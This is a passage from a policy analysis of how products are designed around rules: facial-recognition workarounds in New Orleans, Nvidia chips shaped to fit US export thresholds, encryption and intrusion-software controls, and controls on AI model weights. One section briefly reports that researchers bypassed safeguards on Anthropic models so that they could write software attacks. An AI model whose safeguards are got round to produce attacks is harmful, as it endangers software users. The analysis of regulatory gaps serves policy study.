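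Steelberg described Track as a way to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". This is unusually direct evidence that a company designed a product with restrictions on facial recognition in mind. He also gave a non-legal reason, that faces are often hidden or too blurred to match, and hoped Track would clear innocent people as well as help find guilty ones. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, called it a "culling tool" that picks out the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police in places that ban facial recognition were using Track.

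Whether such use would defeat a ban depends on why legislators passed it. If they were worried about software that misidentifies people with dark skin, a search for a blue coat is less obviously a problem. However, a Veritone spokesperson said that Track uses skin tone to tell people apart, though customers cannot search by it. If legislators wanted to stop police from following people around a city, Track allows much of what they tried to prevent.

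A ban on using "biometric data" would not clearly cover Track either. Wessler notes that the phrase usually means lasting characteristics such as faces and fingerprints, but that body size is a less clear case. Under the EU's draft guidelines, a search by clothing uses no biometric data, while a search by body size and hair would probably count as categorisation without sensitive characteristics, which is not high-risk. Track could still be high-risk as a tool for profiling people in criminal investigations, because the EU's definition of profiling includes analysing someone's movements. To cover Track directly, drafters could regulate software that follows an individual across several cameras by any combination of attributes. Unless limited to police use or public places, that definition would probably also cover a shop that traces a thief between its own aisles.

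### The New Orleans camera network

In New Orleans, a private organisation operated the facial recognition technology that the law regulated, and police received the results. In 2022, the city council replaced a ban on police use of facial recognition with an ordinance that allowed it under conditions. Police could search for specific suspects in violent crimes but could not use the technology to track people generally in public. They had to send a still image to a state centre, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match, and report their searches to the council. An earlier draft would also have required a judge's approval. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council removed that requirement after judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough.

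According to The Washington Post, police records showed only one case since October 2022 in which this procedure had helped lead to an arrest. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had built a network of about 5,000 cameras on homes and businesses. From early 2023, more than 200 of them could recognise faces. The software compared passers-by with a watchlist Lagarde had compiled partly from police mug shots, and sent the names and locations of possible matches to an app on officers' phones. Project NOLA claimed that the cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, and none of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

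The organisation had no contract with the city and received no money from it. Officers signed up for the alerts individually, as Lagarde explained in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). He said police could not search the system or change the watchlist, and the owners who hosted the cameras could switch them off if they lost trust in him. A police spokesman said the department "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" its members' use of AI systems on the network.

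Jason Williams, the district attorney, argued that a call from Lagarde about a crime was no different from a call from a neighbour looking out of a window. According to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025), this argument is possible because the ordinance's guidelines assumed that police would do the searching.

The comparison with a neighbour would be stronger if information had gone only from Project NOLA to the police. In one case that The Washington Post reconstructed, a detective looking for a phone thief sent Project NOLA still pictures from the city's own cameras. Lagarde used a clothing search to find better footage, then facial recognition to find a possible name. After police obtained a warrant, he added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter. A police sergeant replied that the detective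 had asked only for videos of the suspect, not his location. Even on that account, the police started the search, which does not happen when a neighbour calls them.

Avoidance by design requires compliance with the letter of the law, so it is doubtful that New Orleans is an example. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, after The Washington Post had begun requesting records. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she had concluded they probably violated the ordinance. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, an article for the privacy group EPIC, calls the programme a clear violation. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana says in Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance did not allow live facial recognition from an outside organisation. No court appears to have ruled on the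 question. Similarly, police in San Francisco and Austin got around bans by asking officers in neighbouring places to run the searches.

Kirkpatrick then asked the council for looser rules. She told The Washington Post that she would prefer a city-run network without Project NOLA, with limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests. Two council members proposed an ordinance to allow the live alerts, but one withdrew it in August 2025, saying it needed further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The 2022 ordinance therefore stayed in place. That September, Project NOLA cut off the department's remote access to its cameras in a separate dispute over footage that had reached a television producer. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that the live face alerts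 remained suspended when Project NOLA restored access.

The pause may have changed how the information was passed on more than what it contained. The cameras kept alerting Project NOLA's staff. Lagarde said in May 2025 that the staff passed on the locations of wanted people by phone, text and email, and in September he told Axios that matches were still going to the state police and federal agencies. In April 2026, Stanley wrote in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the programme was still operating despite the claimed pause, and in more troubling ways than the first reports had described.

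A rule on how police use facial recognition does not clearly cover a phone call to police from someone else who has used it. The council could close that gap by applying the ordinance to any facial recognition result police request or receive, whoever ran the search. Officers would then have to record such calls, which would produce evidence that is now missing. Project NOLA publishes only some of its matches, and the city's chief public defender says it does not have to share the others with defence lawyers because it is private.

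## Setting a technical threshold: export controls on AI chips

A numerical limit is easier to apply than the biometric definitions, but easier to design around. US export controls on AI chips are the best-documented example. The government has revised its limits repeatedly since 2022, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has designed chips to stay under them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which goods companies need a licence to export. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It could not test what Chinese buyers would do with each chip, so it used the chip's speed as a proxy.

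### The 2022 limits and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was 4,800 points of processing performance. The second was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips, not counting its links to working memory.

The bureau later named the first measure total processing performance (TPP). It is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips can often do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and multiplying by length keeps this from distorting the score. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both have a TPP of 4,800.

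Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It transfers data to other Nvidia chips at 600 GB/s. It therefore exceeded the first limit by 4% and met the second exactly, which suggests the bureau chose the limits with this chip in mind.

Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but transferred data more slowly, at 400 GB/s. Nvidia then released the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the transfer rate cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 scored 15,832 points, more than three times the first limit, and still needed no licence.

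Nvidia could do this because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions. A designer can avoid such a rule by failing whichever condition is easier to fail. The transfer-rate condition also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s, so Nvidia could not sell an ordinary A100 with its rate lowered by a setting that customers could change back.

Developers split the training of a large model across many chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links leave chips idle for longer while they wait for data. But engineers can reduce the waiting by rearranging the calculation so that chips exchange less. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

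### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the transfer limit, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) noted, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. Both the A800 and the H800 now needed one.

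The rule also had to deal with smaller chips. If a company cut an H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would score 3,958, below the limit, and a customer could buy four. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits. Cutting a die into quarters divides both its TPP and its area by four, so the density stays the same.

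A chip fell into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if it met either of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more

The bureau normally refused licences to send these chips to China. It put a chip in the lighter category, 3A090.b, if it met either of the following:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92
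- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92

Exporters of data-centre chips in the lighter category could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection instead of applying for a licence.

Companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate operations per second, so the 2023 rule also set a formula. It doubles the number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third) and multiplies the result by bit length. If a chip works with several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters must use the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, but not speeds that depend on skipping zeros. The manufacturer therefore supplies the evidence, as a provider does when it describes its system's intended purpose under the EU AI Act. But a chipmaker has less freedom to understate its chip's speed, because customers choose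 chips partly by that figure.

The density formula counts only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's density by adding a large slab of cheap, older silicon. Adding modern silicon that does no arithmetic would lower it, because the formula counts that area. A chip below 1,600 points is not covered by these limits, whatever its density. Ten hypothetical chips, each with a tenth of an H100's arithmetic, would score 1,583 apiece and need no licence under these limits, though wiring together so many small chips would be expensive.

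The 2023 rule also contained a purpose-based test. It exempted chips below 4,800 points that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, mainly to spare gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300. In December 2023 the company introduced the RTX 4090 D in China, with about 10% fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700.

### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The chip missed the first condition of the lighter category only because its TPP was 32 points too low, and the second only because its density was too low. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without notifying the bureau.

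The H20's large die helped keep the chip outside the rule. The die has the same area as the H100's, but the H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the rule would have covered the chip. The density measure was meant to stop companies from selling powerful chips in small pieces, but it also let Nvidia sell a weak chip on a large piece of silicon. Nvidia still paid for that silicon, which made the H20 an expensive way to provide computing power.

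The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for the versions with the fastest links.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | Covered |
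| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20's transfer rate is back at 900 GB/s because the bureau no longer measured it. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its working memory, is higher than the H100's. The bureau had never limited memory bandwidth for processors, and in 2022 it had explicitly excluded memory links from the transfer rate.

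Memory bandwidth matters most when running a trained language model. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user, an H20 can read them about 57 times per second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 can therefore generate text faster, although it can do far less arithmetic per second. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Arithmetic also matters more in training and in processing long prompts.

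In December 2024 the bureau added controls on some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. The controls covered memory sold as a component, to keep it from Chinese chipmakers, but not memory already built into a processor such as the H20.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It therefore restored the interconnect test that the bureau had dropped in 2023 and added a memory bandwidth test, which the bureau had never applied to processors. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308, a rival chip.

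The government imposed this requirement by telling companies directly instead of publishing new numerical limits. Nvidia could not easily design to it, because nobody outside the government knew how the two bandwidths would be combined. A chip with 10% less memory bandwidth than the H20 and 10% faster links might or might not have needed a licence. This uncertainty made redesign risky, but it also made product planning hard for honest companies.

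The H20 had been the main chip Nvidia could legally sell in China, according to RTHK's *Nvidia set back by new US ban on H20 chip* (2025). Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month, and a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Meeting the published limits did not protect Nvidia when they changed, and a chip designed to sit 1.3% below a limit has few other buyers once the limit moves.

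The government reversed course within months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales. The licence requirement still covered the same chips, including the H20, but officials had changed how they treated applications.

### Compliant products or a failed rule

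Nvidia's supporters can argue that all of these chips were lawful products that met the published limits. The bureau wanted to restrict the most advanced technology without undercutting American companies or unduly restricting trade, so it chose a speed below which chips could be sold. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) described the H20 simply as designed to comply with earlier curbs. On this view, a company that sells a slower chip because the government restricts faster ones is doing what the government wanted. Smuggling restricted chips is different because it breaks the rule.

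Critics see the same chips as evidence that the limits failed. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, arguing that the Chinese company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The think tank thought that this facility and the machine DeepSeek used to train V3 very likely broke a separate rule on supercomputers in China. It was arguing for restrictions on the H20 at the time, and no official finding accompanies the claim. If it is right, the buyers broke a rule on use even though Nvidia's design complied with the rule on chips.

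The critics have the better argument about the A800 and H800. The bureau wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models, and these two did the same arithmetic as the chips it had restricted. Its explanation of the 2023 rule refers to preventing "technical workarounds". The A800 and H800 therefore fit Yew and colleagues' definition of avoision.

The H20 is a harder case because it had 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100. The 2023 rule was mainly about training, for which the H20 was much worse. The H20 was good at running models, a use the limits did not measure well. By November 2026 the bureau was describing its concern as the training or running of advanced models, and under that aim the H20 looks much more like a gap in the rule. A designer can only defeat an intent that lawmakers had when they wrote the limit, so the H20 is better evidence that the bureau measured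 too little than that Nvidia avoided the rule.

### The limits in force in December 2026

The 2023 limits still determine which processors need a licence. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, confirmed in June that the licence requirement for both categories applied to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to their subsidiaries. The requirement applies wherever the chips are located. The bureau's May 2026 guidance applies the same rule to a Chinese company's data centre abroad.

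The treatment of licence applications has changed more than the limits. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. Under a January rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), officials review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule introduced a published memory bandwidth limit for processors, but as a condition for more lenient treatment.

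The new limits are just above the specifications of existing chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre contractor, calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X, which is 1% below the TPP limit. The government fitted the limits to chips that already existed, unlike in the case of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit an existing limit. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), the review applies only to chips that were on commercial sale in the United States by 13 January 2026, so a company cannot create a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 and claim the same treatment.

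Exporters must also check their customers, have a reviewer examine every shipment before it leaves, and send China no more than half the volume of a chip that they ship to US customers. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the change, arguing that controls should evolve with technology, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports. Critics emphasise the H200's greater power, which *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, a forum post, puts at six times the H20's. By TPP the ratio is 6.7, but the H200's memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s is only 1.2 times the H20's, so the size of the concession depends on whether a buyer wants to train models or run them.

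Foundries, which make chips for other companies, may not know how fast a customer's finished chip will be. A January 2025 rule requires them to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre processor. One way to rebut this, according to ArentFox Schiff, is to show that the packaged chip contains no high-bandwidth memory and has fewer than a set number of transistors. That number is 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The TPP limits have no such schedule and stay the same unless amended.

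### From chips to data centres

A limit on individual chips restricts large clusters only by making them more expensive. To match the TPP of 1,000 H100s, a buyer needs about 6,700 H20s, with more electricity, more space and a larger network. Some of that performance is lost while the chips wait for one another. A rich company can bear these costs, and the bureau acknowledged in 2023 that chips in the lighter category could train large systems if the buyer was "sufficiently well-resourced".

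Until recently a company could also avoid the controls by renting chips instead of buying them. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore use restricted chips in a data centre in another country without anybody needing a licence to serve it.

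The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, addresses this by setting a threshold for data centres. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Computing for commercial recommender systems doesn't count towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one unit. The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies, and repeals most of the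 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. The January policy on the H200 appears to remain in place, since Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include it.

The cluster limit still depends on the chip limits, because the new control covers only exports of chips in the restricted categories. A foreign data centre with 50,000 H20s would have a total TPP of 118 million, almost ten times the threshold, but would apparently fall outside the control. Few operators would choose H20s, though, if they could buy something faster.

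Suppose instead that a Chinese company rents 700 H200s from each of three unconnected data centres. Each site provides about 11 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the company has 33 million in total. It could not easily train one large model this way, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly and the sites would then probably count as linked. It could, however, run a copy of a finished model at each site and divide its customers among them, because the copies do not need to communicate. The limit therefore restricts training more effectively than running a model. To cover both, a rule would have to add up what each customer rents from every provider, and no single provider has that information.

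## Export controls on software, surveillance tools and model weights

Regulators can compare a chip's speed with a limit, but most software has no comparable number, and the harm it does often depends on who buys it. Export law therefore has two ways of covering dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military or repressive uses. A control list describes items by their technical properties, and exporters need a licence for anything that matches. An end-use control, often called a catch-all, can require a licence for an unlisted item because of what the buyer will use it for, such as making chemical weapons.

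Governments negotiate many entries on export control lists together, for example in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, explains that lists are hard to keep current when technology changes quickly, and that products just outside a technical threshold can still serve the uses a law is meant to prevent. Catch-all controls are intended to fill those gaps.

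### Encryption and the slot

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market programs only if their encryption keys were short, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a weaker one abroad.

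Officials could check key length easily, but computers soon made the 40-bit limit obsolete. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape session in about eight days by trying keys on idle machines. In late 1996 the government allowed 56 bits for companies that promised to add a way to recover keys. By 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a 56-bit key in less than three days.

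Companies also looked for designs that a rule on key length would not cover. One was to export a program that contained no encryption, and so had no key to measure, but had a slot where a foreign customer could plug in a strong encryption module bought elsewhere. The US government responded by controlling the slot. Its export regulations came to define an "open cryptographic interface" as a mechanism that lets a customer insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. Microsoft designed Windows to load only encryption modules that carried Microsoft's digital signature, so its interface was not open in this sense.

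The definition leaves out general interfaces, which accept add-ons of any kind and contain no encryption themselves. It would therefore probably not cover an email program that accepts add-ons for translation, spelling or encryption. It would cover an email program with an interface made for encryption add-ons, although a foreign customer could end up with the same secure email from either one. A broader definition would have covered nearly every program that accepts add-ons.

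The rules did not cover printed books either. In 1997 the makers of PGP, an email encryption program, sent its source code abroad on paper, and volunteers scanned the pages to rebuild the program. In January 2000 the government gave up the key-length limit for most retail products, which companies could then export after a one-time review. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption too, so the limit mainly hurt American ones.

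### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar states added an entry on "intrusion software" in December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined it as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data, or alters a program's normal course so that it runs instructions from outside.

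The states listed the tools for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list the software itself, so a traveller whose phone is infected does not need a licence to cross a border.

This wording also covered much ordinary security research. To prove that a browser has a flaw, a researcher writes a short program that bypasses the browser's defences and makes it run outside instructions. That program meets the definition because it works the same way as an attack. Emailing an explanation of it to the browser's maker in another country could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to adopt the entry in 2015, security companies and researchers objected in hundreds of comments. The government went back to the other Wassenaar states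 to renegotiate instead of putting the proposal into force.

The states revised the entry in December 2017. They narrowed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", and exempted certain tools that only deliver software updates with the owner's permission. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability to those who can fix it or to respond to a cyber incident.

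The exemptions for disclosure and incident response depend on purpose. A researcher doesn't need a licence to explain a flaw to the company that will repair it, but may need one to give the same explanation to a spyware maker. The United States adopted the revised entry in 2021 with an exception for most sales. Exporters can't use the exception if they know or have reason to know that somebody will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. The states started with a purely technical description but ended up having to consider use.

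### Surveillance tools under the EU Dual-Use Regulation

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation combines the Wassenaar lists with a new catch-all for surveillance tools. According to SIPRI, governments have added five categories of cyber-surveillance tools to the EU's list since 2013. One covers devices that imitate a mobile phone mast to intercept calls. SIPRI calls all the listed tools "single-use" because their makers design them for police and intelligence agencies. States have been unwilling to list tools with many legitimate buyers, for fear of disrupting trade in cybersecurity products.

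Article 5 of the Regulation covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that a buyer may use for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A national authority can require an exporter to get a licence if the buyer intends, or may intend, such a use. An exporter that is "aware" of the intended use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

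Article 5 applies only to cyber-surveillance items, which Article 2(20) defines as those "specially designed" for watching people covertly by gathering or analysing data from information and telecoms systems. The exporter therefore has to examine the product's design first, because the buyer's plans matter only if the product meets this definition.

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024) interpret "specially designed" to mean that a product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other possible uses. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) objected that an earlier, broader draft would have counted an item that was "at least suitable" for covert surveillance. The final text keeps suitability as part of the test but adds the main purpose.

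Video analytics can fall outside this definition. The guidelines exclude cameras that film public places, because cameras do not take data from information systems. A system that combines cameras with AI could be covered, as could face recognition software that analyses stored video, but only if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. SIPRI doubts that software fed by publicly visible cameras would qualify, since surveillance is covert only when people cannot objectively expect it. The guidelines partly address this doubt by treating surveillance in a public place as potentially covert if somebody diverts the data to a purpose that the people filmed do not know about. But an exporter might not know about the diversion either, and the diversion would be weak evidence of what the software was designed for.

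Suppose a European company develops a program that searches video for people by clothing, and sells it mainly to shops tracing thieves. A foreign interior ministry then orders it and explains in writing that it wants to trace protesters. Even though the exporter knows this, Article 5 probably does not apply, because the program's main purpose was retail security. A government could still stop the sale, because Article 9 lets a member state restrict unlisted dual-use items for human rights reasons. If the company had designed the same functions for secret police investigations, Article 5 could apply.

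A company could also copy the encryption makers and export a video platform that has no face recognition but has a slot for it. The EU guidelines ask exporters to consider whether a product could become part of an abusive system. They list warning signs, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance or a sale that includes items for configuring a system known for abuse. These signs help show what the buyer intends, but they do not make a general platform a specially designed item. The EU could follow the US response on encryption and control slots made for face recognition modules, but a general video interface would still not be covered.

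SIPRI found in October 2024 that authorities and exporters had made only limited use of Article 5, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. The guidelines left out the case studies that businesses had asked for. Limited use doesn't show that companies were designing around the rule, since a vendor unsure whether the rule covers its product has little reason to redesign the product.

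### The control on closed model weights

The United States applied the list approach to AI models in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the worldwide licensing scheme that also covered chips, created entry 4E091 for the trained parameters, or weights, of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private.

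The bureau chose to control weights because they are the part of a model that outsiders find hardest to reproduce. Anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and after a single leak, copies can go anywhere. The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and set the limit at 10^26 operations because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world. It promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

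Exporters could send weights without a licence to companies headquartered in 18 allied countries and territories if those companies met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse licences for anywhere else. Three further provisions limited what the control covered:

- **Published weights needed no licence.** The bureau knew of no open model above 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.
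- **Developers could build on published weights.** Extra training on an open model did not bring it under the control unless it exceeded a limit. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.
- **The threshold rose with the best open model.** A closed model was exempt if its training had taken fewer operations than were needed to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks.

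If somebody published an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations would become exempt, and the allowance for extra training on open models would rise to 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Controlling weaker closed models would achieve little, since a thief could download the open one instead. But this means any company in the world, including a Chinese one, could have relaxed the US control by publishing a better model.

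The exemption for publication also meant that a developer would have needed a licence to give its weights to a single hospital in Brazil, but not to publish them for everybody. The bureau expected to refuse such a licence. Few companies would give away a product worth billions of dollars to avoid needing a licence, so this was probably a small risk. But people who want a program to spread will use an exemption for publication, as the printed PGP code showed.

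The rule placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces. A foreign customer could query the most powerful model as long as the weights stayed on a secure server. This was a sensible limit if the developer's safeguards worked for remote users.

### Abandonment and a gap of eighteen months

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the bureau's head told enforcement officials not to enforce it. In a policy statement issued at the same time, the department warned exporters that they might need a licence for advanced chips if they knew a Chinese company would use the chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The government had moved from controlling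 the model through a list entry to controlling the hardware according to its end use.

However, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against it, because the government normally has five years to bring a case. A company that exported weights in 2025 in line with the department's public statements may therefore have broken the law.

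The bureau had meanwhile tried to replace the rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March. According to Morrison Foerster, the old rule was formally repealed only by the November 2026 rule on remote access, which removed entry 4E091. Since then the US control list has had no entry for the weights of advanced models.

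### The Anthropic letter

On 12 June 2026 the government tried a different approach. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, a US AI developer, a letter requiring a licence before it exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign person access to them, including foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The 2025 rule had left this kind of remote misuse to developers' safeguards.

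The entry on intrusion software would probably not have covered the models, because it applies to software specially designed to generate or deliver such attacks, and these models had many other uses. A version trained specifically to write attacks would be a closer case.

Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. After a review, the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), ending an order that had lasted eighteen days.

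The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on an end-use rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual support for a risk from foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using these grounds to require licences for every foreign person in every country. The bureau had long held that remote use was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the order before the case could resolve much.

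A letter to a named company has an advantage over a published definition because the company cannot redesign or rename its product to avoid the control before the letter arrives. The government had used the same method on Nvidia's H20 chip. However, other developers have to guess what would lead the government to send them a letter. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without any order. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary list category. Developers would then know the limit and could design their models to stay just below it.

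### Harmless tools and unknown buyers

Suppose a company sells a network analysis program to 100 foreign customers, two of which are security services that will use it against dissidents. If the program is on a control list, the company must apply for 100 licences. Officials can examine every buyer, but 98 of the applications delay harmless sales. If only an end-use control applies, those 98 sales go ahead, and whether the other two are stopped depends on what the company learns about the buyers. One security service might order under its own name, while the other might order through a distributor that calls it a telecoms operator. The company could then supply the second service without a licence and probably without breaking the law.

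An end-use control can thus reward an exporter for not asking questions. The EU guidelines are meant to prevent this by requiring exporters to take steps to find out about the buyer, although being "aware" still requires positive knowledge, not just a theoretical risk. US regulations define "knowledge" more broadly, to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The US wording is better suited to the distributor's sale, because a company that ignored an implausible address or a strange order could not simply claim ignorance. Neither version helps if the distributor lies convincingly, because then only the government is likely to know the truth. Both systems let it tell the exporter that a licence is required.

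Overly broad control lists are easier to detect than harmful sales that end-use controls fail to stop. People affected by an overly broad list complain, as security researchers did in 2015, while the victims of a harmful sale may never learn which company supplied the software. A regulator that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore tend to narrow its lists and leave its end-use controls unchanged, even if the missed sales do more harm.

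Technical thresholds and end-use tests can also work together. The November 2026 control on remote access applies only to chips in the restricted categories, and only when a data centre will give companies from China or another embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. It therefore requires only exporters of advanced chips to ask who will use them. The control also avoids the legal problem of the Anthropic letter, because it requires a licence for the chips without treating remote access as an export.

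A data centre could comply when it buys its chips and rent them to a Chinese company a year later. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement also covers this change of use, even if the data centre's operator was not part of the original sale. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to companies from embargoed countries have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. A control based only on what the exporter knew when it shipped the chips would not cover either case.

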